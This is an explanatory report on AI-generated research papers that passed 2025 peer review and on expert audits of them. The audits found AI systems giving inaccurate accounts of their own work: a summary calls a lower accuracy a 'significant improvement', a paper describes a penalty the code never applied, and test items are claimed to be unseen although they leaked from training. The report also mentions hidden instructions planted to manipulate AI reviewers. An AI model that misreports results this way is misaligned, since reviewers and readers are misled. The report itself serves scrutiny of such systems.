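# AI-generated research papers: what passed peer review and what expert audits found

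## How does an AI system produce a research paper, and what does peer review check?

An AI-generated paper is a research paper whose idea, experiments, analysis and text come from an AI system, even if people chose the topic or picked among several outputs. The software that produces these papers is called an automated research system. It runs on large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from vast amounts of it and can also write code, plan work and draft prose. The best-known systems do research on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and don't need a laboratory.

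In 2025, several AI-generated papers passed peer review at workshops and at one leading conference. In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and their review is lighter. People who later compared papers of this kind with the code and logs behind them found serious faults that the reviewers had missed.

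### From a topic to a finished paper

The AI Scientist-v2, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic partners, is a useful example because its makers published the code, the prompts and many of the intermediate files. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) first described the system. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes it more fully and gives the settings.

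A run starts from a text that sets the topic, such as a workshop's call for papers. A language model proposes an idea in a fixed format that includes a title, hypothesis, related work, abstract, planned experiments, and risks. Before settling on the idea, it must search Semantic Scholar, an online database of scientific papers, at least once. A language model also judges whether an idea is too close to existing work, and the system discards it if so.

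The system then runs experiments in four stages. In one run that the makers published, it tested a training method meant to stop an image classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. In stage 1, the system got a minimal program working on coloured digits. In stage 2, it added a second dataset, of coloured clothing images, and tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the size of each learning step and the number of passes through the data. In stage 3, it investigated the research question itself, using a revised method, a third dataset and a stronger network. In stage 4, it ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or vary one component to measure how much it contributes.

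Each stage is a tree search. Each node in the tree is one attempt, with a plan, a script, its results and its plots. A language model writes the script, and the system runs it for at most an hour. If the script crashes, the system labels the node "buggy". If it runs, a second script draws plots from the saved numbers, and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) inspects them. An unclear axis or a missing legend also makes the node "buggy". The system then picks several nodes and creates new ones from them in parallel, repairing the buggy ones and refining the others. A language model chooses which working node to refine based on scores, training curves and the quality of the plots. For the papers that Sakana AI submitted to a 2025 workshop, the budget was 21 nodes in stage 1 and 12 in each later stage.

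The "buggy" label is narrow, so a script that runs cleanly and draws tidy plots can still count as a success even if it tests something other than the hypothesis. The system does include a model that criticises the code, but its prompt contains the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because a later step is meant to handle that. That step repeats the chosen experiments with different random starting points to calculate averages and standard deviations.

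At the end of each stage, a language model compares the tips of the tree and selects only one as the starting point for the next stage. In their 2026 account, Yamada and colleagues give two different rules for ending stage 2. In the main description, training has to stabilise and the code has to run on at least two datasets. In the supplement, the new code has to beat the baseline, the standard method used for comparison, on measures that the language model itself defined. The second rule would filter for favourable results before the main experiments begin.

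The choice of branch can greatly affect the result. In the image-classifier run, three stage 1 scripts for the same method reached accuracies of 0.6957, 0.9485 and 0.9555 on the digit-colour combination that the classifier handled worst. The automatic summary still described the lowest accuracy as a "significant improvement".

A language model summarizes the record of the experiments, and the model that drafts the paper receives this summary along with the idea, the plotting script and descriptions of the figures. The prompt rules out any results "not in the logs", but it doesn't include the logs themselves. The system searches Semantic Scholar for citations in up to 20 rounds, then revises the draft in response to a formatting checker and the vision-language model's comments on the figures. A full run takes between several hours and about 15 hours.

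The last step is self-review. An AI reviewer, a language-model system that reads a paper and writes a review with scores and a decision, produces five reviews and merges them into one. It works from the text of the PDF. It does not search the literature or receive the run artifacts, which are the code, logs and result files generated during the research. Yamada and colleagues left out the logs so that the AI reviewer would judge under the same conditions as a human reviewer.

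### Training, validation and test data

Most of the numbers in a machine-learning paper are scores on data, and their meaning depends on which data was used. Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to make choices during development, such as which settings to use, which variant to keep and when to stop. They use the test set only after all the choices are final, and the score on it estimates how well the finished model would do on new data.

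The estimate is reliable only if no information about the test examples has reached the training process. If the training set contains copies of test examples, a model can score well by memorizing them, and this data leakage makes a method look better than it is. Choosing a variant by its test score also inflates the result. Suppose twelve variants are equally good, and chance scatters their scores with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best score will on average be about 1.6 points above the mean, although that variant is no better than the rest. Testing the chosen variant on a fresh test set removes this excess if the choice was made on validation data, but if it was made on the test set, the excess remains in the score reported in the paper.

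A system that tries dozens of variants needs to keep its test data strictly separate from its training and validation data. The AI Scientist-v2 downloads datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and many of them are already split. It can also generate artificial data, which its own script then splits. The prompt's template for saving results has fields only for training and validation scores. But in the image-classifier run, the record of one stage 4 node lists accuracy "on the test set" among its performance measures, and measures of this kind guide the search. If the label is right, the system could have used test scores to choose between branches.

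### The first AI Scientist

The 2024 version, described in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), was simpler. For each topic, it started from a code template that included plotting code, a blank paper format and a small, complete experiment that people had written, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposed changes to the template and ran up to five experiments in sequence, with up to four attempts to repair each one that failed. A paper cost roughly $10 to $15.

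Only the makers' own AI reviewer scored these papers. Based on its scores, Sakana AI announced that the system could produce papers worth a "Weak Accept" at a top conference. For one topic, the 38 papers from the best-performing language model averaged 3.82 on a ten-point scale. The highest score was 6, about the average for accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the 2026 account, a newer AI reviewer gave what appears to be the same batch, minus one paper, an average of 2.97 and a highest score of 4.

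Sakana AI's claim that version 2 does away with human-written templates needs a small correction. The blogger lovkush noticed in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* that the prompt for generating ideas still refers to a "provided codebase". However, the example code in the public repository is generic enough to serve many research questions, and lovkush acknowledged that the post might have misunderstood something. Version 2 has a wider range than version 1, but its developers state in a note quoted in the same post that it does not necessarily write better papers and succeeds less often.

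### What reviewers receive, and what their scores mean

Reviewers at machine-learning conferences are other researchers in the field. At ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, they bid for the papers they want to review, and an area chair oversees the discussion of each paper and collects the recommendations. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. ICLR's 2025 reviewer guide summarizes the task in four questions: what problem the paper addresses, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. Authors can reply and revise before the final recommendation.

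Reviewers receive a PDF, with at most ten pages of main text at ICLR 2025. Authors may attach code, but ICLR's author guide doesn't require reviewers to open it. NeurIPS has similar rules, and its 2026 handbook allows nine pages plus a checklist and an optional archive for code and data. The handbook lists training and evaluation scripts and their software dependencies as part of the code, but not logs of the actual runs. A reviewer who wonders whether a number in a table came from an experiment will usually have nothing to compare it with.

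ICML, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers in its 2026 instructions to consider whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results, and warns that this often takes the most time. But reviewers judge this from the paper's description of the experiments. They then score the paper from 1 to 4 on each of soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). A good soundness score means that the methods, as described, seem appropriate and seem to support the conclusions.

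Reviewers also give a separate confidence score from 1 to 5. By choosing 3 or lower, a reviewer states that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. One reviewer who recommended accepting an AI-generated paper at the 2025 workshop gave a confidence of 2, which on that form meant the reviewer had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

Workshops deliberately set a lower bar than conferences. Under NeurIPS's current guidelines, workshop submissions, unlike conference papers, may present ideas that are "only partially supported or in progress". Sakana AI submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which covered disappointing or puzzling results in applied deep learning. According to ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines*, papers ran to four pages at most, reviewers did not have to read the appendix, and the criteria were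 rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the theme. The workshop welcomed well-explained negative results, whereas NeurIPS warns that its bar for them is high.

The acceptance rates differ accordingly, at 70% for this workshop and 32% for the main ICLR conference in the same year, according to Yamada and colleagues. At 70%, a typical submission is more likely than not to be accepted, so acceptance alone is weak evidence of quality.

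### Convincing, true to the work, sound

Peer reviewers directly assess whether a paper is convincing, meaning whether a competent reader, going by the text, would find the argument clear and the evidence sufficient. They infer whether the paper describes the work accurately and whether the work is sound. A description is accurate if the experiments took place as described and produced the reported results. Checking this means comparing the paper with the run artifacts, which is called an integrity check. The work is sound if the data, code and comparisons were fit to answer the question. Judging that often requires the code and data as well, and enough knowledge of the field to see what is wrong with them.

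When a person writes a coherent account of an experiment, readers can often reasonably infer that the experiment took place, since someone who can write such an account has normally run the experiment and would risk their reputation by making it up. This inference is weaker for an automated research system, because the model that writes the text works from a summary and can produce fluent prose whatever happened in the runs.

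A paper from the first AI Scientist proposed a network with two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail, to improve diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Lu and colleagues compared the paper with the logs and the code. The main results matched the logs exactly, correctly rounded to three decimals, but the paper listed V100 graphics processors when the runs had used H100s. The system had no access to that information, and readers could not have found the error from the PDF alone.

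Another error was visible to a close reader. The paper reported a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 on one dataset as a "3.3% improvement". Both numbers were genuine, but they measured the distance between generated and real data, so the rise meant a worse result.

The most serious problem was in the code. The branch for local detail was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. A layer expanded each data point from two numbers to four, but the next lines used only the first two, so the enlargement had no real effect. The method still beat the baseline on some datasets. Lu and colleagues suspected that this was because the network resembled a mixture of experts, a known design in which one component weights and combines the outputs of several sub-networks, rather than for the reason given in the paper. The makers' AI reviewer rated the paper's soundness 3 out of 4. It recommended rejection,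 mainly because of the simple datasets, the amount of computation required and the limited theoretical justification, and only asked for a fuller explanation of the enlargement step.

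## Which AI-generated papers were accepted, and what did people contribute?

In 2025, three companies reported that papers from their automated research systems had passed peer review at ICLR workshops. The systems were Carl from Autoscience Institute, Zochi from Intology, and The AI Scientist-v2 from Sakana AI. Intology later had a Zochi paper accepted at a main conference. Both the amount of human work and the standard for acceptance varied a lot among these papers.

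### Carl and Zochi at the ICLR 2025 workshops

Autoscience announced its AI system Carl on 3 March 2025. ICLR workshops had accepted three of Carl's four submissions, and according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), the reviewers did not know that the author was an AI system. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reports that the papers were accepted in the Tiny Papers track, which is for very short papers.

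Some of the less flattering details about Carl's papers come from Sakana AI, a competitor of Autoscience. A footnote in Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) quotes Autoscience's own account, in which people wrote the related-work section, polished the language, and edited the citations and formatting by hand. The footnote adds that the reviewers on average recommended rejection, and that the organisers accepted the papers anyway in a track that aims to be inclusive. Sakana AI had an interest in playing down Carl's result, but readers can check its account against the reviews of two of the papers, which Autoscience published.

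An improved version of Carl then produced a full-length paper, which another ICLR 2025 workshop track accepted. The paper tests whether a simple classifier can use a language model's internal state early in a text to predict whether the model will refuse a request, and reports 93.1% accuracy. Autoscience says people made only minor edits to the paper's citations and formatting, Buntz reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first...* (2025). According to ChadGPT's *Meet Carl*, Autoscience withdrew Carl's workshop papers to avoid controversy, but this blog post, which draws on the AI News article, is a weak source for such an important detail.

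Zochi had two papers at ICLR 2025 workshops, according to the forum post *AI-authored papers*. One presented CS-ReFT, which adapts a language model to new tasks by training a tiny fraction of its parameters. The other, Siege, was an early version of the paper that was later accepted at a main conference. People gave Zochi feedback while it worked and edited the final text, according to the LessWrong forum post *An AI researcher has written a paper on optimizing AI*. Yamada and colleagues say that people also steered Zochi's experiments and made the figures, and that Intology itself described the process as a collaboration between humans and AI. Neither Carl nor Zochi is openly available, so outsiders cannot determine how often people intervened.

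### Sakana AI's three submissions

The ICBINB workshop reviewed 43 papers, including three from The AI Scientist-v2. Two of the three were not accepted. The third described a training penalty meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it did not help. Reviewers gave this paper 6, 7 and 6 on a ten-point scale, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 means a good paper. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions.

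Sakana AI had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the reviewers thought of them. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, in which they would normally weigh the reviews and decide, so nobody formally accepted the paper. Sakana AI uses "passing peer review" to mean that the average score was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and it acknowledges that a meta-reviewer could still have rejected the paper. The organisers told Yamada and colleagues that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. That is easy to believe, because the paper was in the top 45% at a workshop that accepted 70%. Carl's first papers, by contrast, were formally accepted despite scores that pointed to rejection.

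Sakana AI's researchers also reviewed the three papers themselves and found none good enough for the main ICLR conference. In their first announcement, they thought all three might qualify for a workshop. In the technical report of April 2025, Yamada and colleagues considered only one good enough for a workshop, the same one that the workshop's reviewers had favoured. They already knew the reviewers' scores, so their agreement is little extra evidence of the paper's quality.

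### How people chose the three papers

In that report, Yamada and colleagues say the system first generated around twenty ideas on core machine learning. The researchers then changed the prompt to favour practical uses, and the system generated about twenty more. People picked three ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second. The system ran the whole process several times for each idea, starting from different random seeds, and people submitted the best manuscript for each.

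The exact counts in the supplement to the 2026 account by Yamada and colleagues are close to the earlier counts for core machine learning but much higher for applied ideas.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (scores 6, 7, 6) | 25, shared with the next row | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise calibration | 25, shared with the row above | 6 | 7 |
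| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

That makes 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups for three submissions. The paper with the passing scores was one of 24 write-ups.

People filtered the work at every step. They checked whether an idea suited the workshop and whether current language models could realistically carry it out. They dropped experiment attempts if the code crashed, the design did not faithfully reflect the hypothesis, or either stage 1 or stage 2 failed to produce a working node. They then checked the drafts for missing citations and figures, wrong length, unclear legends and duplicated plots.

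The applied paper needed more human help. Real-world data often has to be prepared by hand, so the researchers picked several datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts data and programming contests, including one of crop pests and one of chest X-rays. From the 136 applied ideas, they chose one that fitted the pest data.

The check on experimental design was probably the most valuable of these, because the system's "buggy" label does not catch a script that tests the wrong thing. People checked for such errors when they chose what to submit, but the paper that passed still had test examples in its training data.

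### Is a selected paper still "fully AI-generated"?

Yamada and colleagues argue that it is. Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of the submitted papers. They compare their role to that of a professor who looks over many students' work and decides which drafts are ready to send out. Without the filtering, they add, the same three papers would still have existed, along with many others, at a higher total cost. They could have removed the human choice by sending every draft to reviewers, but they did not want to.

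This holds up as a claim about who wrote the papers, because choosing a manuscript doesn't change its text. It is much less convincing as a claim about what the system can do by itself. A user who runs The AI Scientist-v2 once gets one of the 37 write-ups, not the best of 24, and nobody knows how reviewers would have scored the 34 that were not submitted. The researchers say they were testing whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, and that they left its success rate for later work.

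Selecting papers also takes scientific judgement. In their 2026 supplement, Yamada and colleagues list "taste", the ability to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery, among the system's long-term weaknesses. People use that skill when they read many drafts and decide which ones are sound. "Fully AI-generated" is therefore a fair description of the text and the experiments, but people decided which papers were worth submitting.

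People changed the Carl and Zochi papers themselves, which Yamada and colleagues treat as the main difference between those systems and their own. Buntz reports that Autoscience instead points to Carl's higher acceptance rate, the meta-review its papers went through, and Sakana AI's choice of a niche workshop for negative results. Sakana AI replies that it chose ICBINB for its broad scope, and that science needs a place to publish failed experiments. The reply is reasonable, but the venue still helped, because a system could submit a failed idea as a finding, while many other venues would have treated the failure as a reason to reject the paper.

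### What one pass in three can show

If each of Sakana AI's three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the workshop's overall rate, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would be accepted would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. With a 32% chance per paper, the rate at the main ICLR conference, it would be 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. A system whose papers were well below the workshop's average would therefore still have been more likely than not to get at least one accepted.

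The two failures don't prove much either. If each paper had a 70% chance of passing, three submissions would produce at most one pass about 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for one success in three tries runs from about 1% to about 91%, so the experiment barely narrows down how often the system's selected papers would pass. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well at a venue with that acceptance rate.

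Autoscience's record of three accepted papers out of four is no stronger as evidence. If its system, Carl, and The AI Scientist-v2 had been equally likely to get papers accepted, Carl would have had at least three of the four acceptances among these seven papers 37% of the time by chance. That calculation assumes that the venues were equally strict, which they were not.

The result shows that an AI-generated paper can pass human peer review. Before 2025, only an AI reviewer had scored The AI Scientist's papers. In 2025, three human reviewers recommended one for acceptance. They were judging a batch of mostly human-written papers and did not know which ones were AI-generated.

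### Zochi's paper at a main conference

In 2025, Intology announced that the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a later Zochi paper for its main proceedings. The conference is selective, having accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before. The paper is about jailbreaking, or getting a language model to give answers that its safety training should prevent. It received a meta-review score of 4, which according to Intology put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. Intology writes that it submitted only this paper.

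One acceptance from one submission at a venue that accepts about one paper in five is stronger evidence than one acceptance from three submissions at a venue that accepts 70%. But people helped prepare and defend the paper. Intology's staff chose the general field, made the figures, and corrected formatting and small writing errors. They went through several rounds of internal review and checked all the results and code before submission. They also answered the ACL reviewers' questions and wrote the rebuttal without Zochi. An ICLR workshop had already accepted the preliminary version.

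Intology nevertheless describes Zochi as the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of this rank. If the company's account is right, "independently" fits the research steps, since Zochi chose the direction within the field, developed and tested the method, and wrote the text. But people handled the rebuttal, which is part of peer review at a main conference. Staff also checked the code and results, which matters even more because a reviewer who sees only the paper can't do that. They could have caught a serious error before submission, and Intology doesn't say how many errors they found. The acceptance is therefore evidence about Zochi working with skilled checkers, and doesn't show how often its unchecked papers would be correct.

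Intology's staff remain the authors of the paper and take responsibility for it. The company recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgements instead.

### Reviewers' time and consent

Conference reviewers mostly work unpaid, for colleagues who do the same for them. A company that submits its system's output gets a free expert evaluation of its product, and reviewers who don't know this have no chance to refuse. The papers also compete for attention with human authors' papers.

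Sakana AI did the most to meet this objection. It had permission from the ICLR leadership and the workshop organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board. After talking with the organisers, it limited itself to three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers. The organisers thought the experiment suited their workshop's theme. ICBINB told reviewers in its guidelines that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, and let them opt out by email until 11 February 2025. Reviews were due on 28 February.

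The 2025 report by Yamada and colleagues is inconsistent about when reviewers were told of the experiment. In two places they write that reviewers knew before the review that some submissions might be AI-generated and could opt out. But under the heading of post-review withdrawal, they write that reviewers were "informed of the experiment only after peer review". The workshop's notice, with its February deadline, supports the first version. The sentence about withdrawal may refer to details such as which papers were involved and who had made them, but the report doesn't make this clear. A warning would make the passing scores slightly more impressive, because reviewers who know that a few papers are AI-generated may read all of them with more suspicion.

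If Undark's account is right, Carl's reviewers had no such warning. Intology's announcement of the ACL paper describes how the company handled safety risks and authorship, but mentions no agreement with the conference about an AI-generated submission. Intology writes that it limited itself to one paper partly to avoid overwhelming the review process.

Intology and Sakana AI disagree about whether reviewers should know that a paper is AI-generated. Intology holds that people should judge a contribution by its substance, not its source. Sakana AI favours as much transparency as possible, though it acknowledges that a label might bias reviewers against the work. It also warns against a future in which systems like its own exist only to pass peer review. Intology's argument would be stronger if reviewers could inspect the substance, but they see only a PDF, so a paper's source is part of their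 evidence that someone ran the experiments.

Some organisers worry more about the volume of AI-written papers than about any single experiment. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that such papers would probably make things "much worse" for peer review. He also said that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions. Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago who helped organise ICBINB, thinks nobody can now take away the ability to generate these papers.

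### Agents4Science: a conference where AI wrote and reviewed

Agents4Science, a conference held online on 22 October 2025, avoided the problem of consent by asking for AI-generated work. It required an AI system as first author of every paper and allowed people as co-authors. Its organisers, mostly at Stanford University, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) that they received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

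Authors had to state the AI's share of the work at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They put it at 95% or more at every stage in 23.3% of all submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input.

That conclusion rests on small numbers. The percentages correspond to about 7 acceptances among 59 almost wholly AI-driven papers (12%) and about 41 among the other 194 (21%). If human involvement made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. There is almost no gap on a broader measure, since papers in which the AI did more than half of the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers. Authors estimated the AI's share of the work themselves,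 and no one checked their estimates.

Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent. Most authors used general-purpose language models, and typically left more of the work to them in the later stages than in the early ones. In comments included with their submissions, authors complained of invented references, faulty code, overstated results and a lack of original ideas.

The organisers ran a program that searched the web for every reference. It flagged none in 111 papers, about 44% of the submissions, and at least one in each of the rest. A flag means only that the search found no match. The organisers also found two papers with hidden instructions designed to manipulate the AI reviewers, and accepted neither.

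The AI reviewers decided which papers a person would see, so the differences between their scores mattered. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73, on a scale that spans five points. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless". The human reviewer of that paper suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable ones.

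Two days before the event, Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches business information systems at the University of Sydney, called a conference of this kind at best "an amusing curiosity" (Science Media Centre Spain, *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors*, 2025). The conference is a weaker test of quality than a human-run venue, since each paper had at most one human reviewer. But it is more informative about how researchers use AI than the company announcements, because the organisers published all the submissions, the reviews and the authors' statements about human involvement, including those for rejected papers.

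### The Nature paper and its reception

On 25 March 2026, Nature published the full account of The AI Scientist by Yamada and colleagues. Nature's reviewers judged this paper, which people wrote about the system. The paper written by the system was reviewed separately, only by the workshop's reviewers, and appears in the supplement. In the abstract, Yamada and colleagues claim only that the system's manuscript passed "the first round of peer review" for a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate.

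Nature's editors published the paper because of how the work was done, not because of what the AI system discovered. The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions*, which appears to reprint the journal's editorial, describes the paper's central finding, that a technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn, as unusually underwhelming.

Other researchers had mixed responses. According to Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist*, a summary of Nature's news coverage, Jevin West called the system "a remarkable technological achievement" but warned that papers of modest originality could flood journals. Maria Liakata, who works on language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that she saw no real novelty in the approach. She expects the future to lie in people working with such systems and scrutinising what they do.

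Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, one of the system's developers, described its papers as "okay but not great". He found some of the ideas creative but thought the logic and writing were not coherent across a whole paper. He said a passable paper cost about $140 and took up to 15 hours of computing. Schneider estimated that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

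## What was wrong with the workshop paper that passed review?

"Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization" is the AI-generated paper that scored 6, 7 and 6 at the ICBINB workshop. The developers of The AI Scientist-v2 published it with comments in the margins, a review of its code, and two of the three workshop reviews. The third reviewer didn't answer their request for permission. Readers can therefore compare the reviewers' assessments of the PDF with what the code did.

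### The idea and the experiment

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who can work out 3+4 and 7*2 can also work out 3*2 without having seen it before, but neural networks often fail at this. The AI Scientist-v2 proposed a remedy using regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

The network was simple. An embedding layer looked up an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each symbol in an expression. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processed the embeddings one at a time and updated its hidden state, another list of numbers that holds information from the symbols processed so far. A final layer turned the last hidden state into an answer.

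With hₜ for the hidden state after symbol t, and T for the number of symbols, the paper defines the penalty as

L_comp = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖², summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

and the total loss as

L_total = L_main + λ · L_comp

Here L_main is the mean squared difference between the network's answers and the correct ones, and λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when the hidden state changes a lot from one symbol to the next. According to the paper, keeping these changes small encourages "additive representations", a simple form of compositionality. The paper gives no further argument for this.

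The original proposal included machine translation and two benchmarks designed to test compositional generalization, SCAN and COGS. The finished paper used only arithmetic expressions that the system generated itself, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value.

Without the penalty, the network reached about 84% accuracy on the test expressions. Larger values of λ reduced the penalty term, as intended, but accuracy didn't improve and sometimes fell. Accuracy also fell as the expressions became more complex, with or without the penalty. The paper concluded that this kind of regularization may not be enough to produce compositional generalization.

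### What the reviewers praised

The reviewer who gave the 7 liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state and thought the comparisons with the baseline showed why the penalty didn't work. This reviewer also thought it important that complex expressions were a bottleneck. The reviewer mainly asked for a better intuition behind the penalty and for tests on other architectures, especially transformers, which might do better because of their attention mechanism. The reviewer's confidence was 4 out of 5.

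One of the reviewers who gave the paper a 6 wrote only two short paragraphs, calling it a good fit for the workshop and asking for experiments on other tasks. According to Yamada and colleagues, all three reviewers wanted a clearer reason why penalising changes in the hidden state should help. That was a sensible question given the text, but the experiment hadn't penalised those changes.

### The penalty acted on the embeddings

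In the training code, the variable "hidden_states" holds the output of the embedding layer, before the LSTM has processed it. For 3+4, the penalty compares the embedding of 3 with that of +, and the embedding of + with that of 4. A symbol has the same embedding in every expression, so this penalty doesn't depend on how the network combines symbols. It just pulls the embeddings of digits and operators toward one another.

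Yamada and colleagues treat this mostly as a problem of description. They recommend changing the notation and using the word "embeddings", though they also suggest trying the penalty on the LSTM's hidden states. The mistake is more serious than a wrong label because the paper draws a conclusion about an intervention that nobody tested. The reviewer's comments about squeezing the hidden state are also about that intervention.

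The printed code also differs from the formula in a way the audit doesn't mention. The formula sums the squared differences across all the numbers in a hidden state, but the code averages them. With the code's default of 64 numbers per embedding, the penalty was 64 times weaker than in the formula for the same λ.

A reader of the PDF could not have established either fact. The auditors found only a possible hint in the appendix that the penalty applied to embeddings. But a reader could tell from the PDF that the idea was weak. In an annotated copy of the paper, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), a reader who signs the notes "liu" points out that a constant hidden state would satisfy the penalty perfectly while ignoring the input. The version in the code has the same flaw. If every symbol had the same embedding, the penalty would be zero and the network couldn't tell 3 from 7. The main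 loss works against such a collapse, but a low penalty is still no evidence of compositionality. The same reader also calls arithmetic a bad test case, since 3+400 should change the hidden state more than 3+4 does.

### Test expressions in the training data

The paper describes the 200 test expressions as "not seen during training". The code drew the training and test expressions separately from the same generator and never removed duplicates. Each expression consisted of two numbers from 1 to 9 and one operator, so there were only 81 possible expressions per operator.

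Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set on average. In their 2026 account, they add that drawing both sets from one generator can be fine when there are very many possible expressions, but that the system did not account for how few there were here.

The true overlap was probably much higher than 57%. Two operators allow 162 expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training examples all miss a particular one is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so about 99.8% of test items should also occur in the training data. The auditors seem to have counted each repeated expression once but divided by the full size of the test set. Drawing 200 times from 162 possibilities produces about 115 different expressions, and 115 is 57% of 200. With all four operators, the overlap would still be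 about 95%.

A careful reviewer might have suspected the leak and asked the authors about it, but confirming it required the code. The paper gives "3+4" and "7*2" as examples. If every expression joins two one-digit numbers with one of four operators, there are at most 400 expressions, too few for 1,000 different training expressions and 200 unseen ones. However, the paper never states the range of numbers, mentions longer and nested expressions, and states outright that the test items were new.

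### How leakage can hide a difference

An example with invented numbers shows how overlap distorts a score. Suppose the network has memorised 57% of the test items and gets all of those right. If its measured accuracy is 84%, its accuracy x on new items follows from

0.84 = 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × x

which gives x = 0.27/0.43, or about 63%. The reported score would overstate the network's ability on new expressions by 21 percentage points.

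The network had not memorised its training data perfectly. If nearly all the test items were also in the training set, most of its mistakes were on expressions it had already trained on. So nobody can calculate its accuracy on new expressions from the published score, which almost entirely measures how well the network learned its training examples.

Leakage can also undermine a negative result like this one, because overlap shrinks the measured differences between methods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline gets 60% of new expressions right and the penalised network 70%, and that both get every memorised item right. With 57% overlap, their measured accuracies would be 82.8% and 87.1%, so the real advantage of 10 points would appear as 4.3 points. With 200 test items per network, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. With 99.8% overlap, the advantage would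 appear as 0.02 points.

The penalty was meant to help with new combinations, possibly while worsening the fit on familiar ones. A test made up of familiar expressions would show only the worse fit. The paper's main finding, that accuracy stayed level or fell as λ grew, is therefore to be expected whether or not the idea works. It doesn't support the conclusion that the penalty fails to improve generalization, which is what the workshop's reviewers had valued in the paper.

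The finding about complex expressions has a similar problem. The paper describes expressions with varying numbers of operators, which suggests a move from 3+4 to an expression such as 3+4*2. But the data-generating function that Yamada and colleagues print always puts one operator in an expression. The number of kinds of operator it could choose from varied instead. Adding multiplication to addition raises the largest possible answer from 18 to 81, while the tolerance stays at 0.5, so the task may have become harder for reasons unrelated to composition. The reviewer who gave the 7 had singled out this finding as an important insight, but no one could have checked it without the code.

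### The 100% accuracy in the appendix

In the appendix, the system added an attention mechanism to the LSTM so that the network could draw on all the symbols in the expression instead of only the last hidden state. According to the text and the caption, this network's accuracy was similar to the baseline's, but the plot shows it at 100%, well above the baseline.

This contradiction is clear from the PDF and bears on the reviewer's question about whether attention would help. The paper reported a relevant experiment, but with the wrong conclusion and in the appendix, which the workshop didn't require reviewers to read.

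Yamada and colleagues doubted the perfect score and ran the experiment again. With numbers from 1 to 9, the attention network again reached 100% and the baseline 85%. With numbers from 10 to 19, the attention network reached 56% and the baseline 0%. The auditors concluded that the original task had been too easy for the attention network. A reader could have guessed this from a perfect score on sums like 3+5, but would have needed the code to test it.

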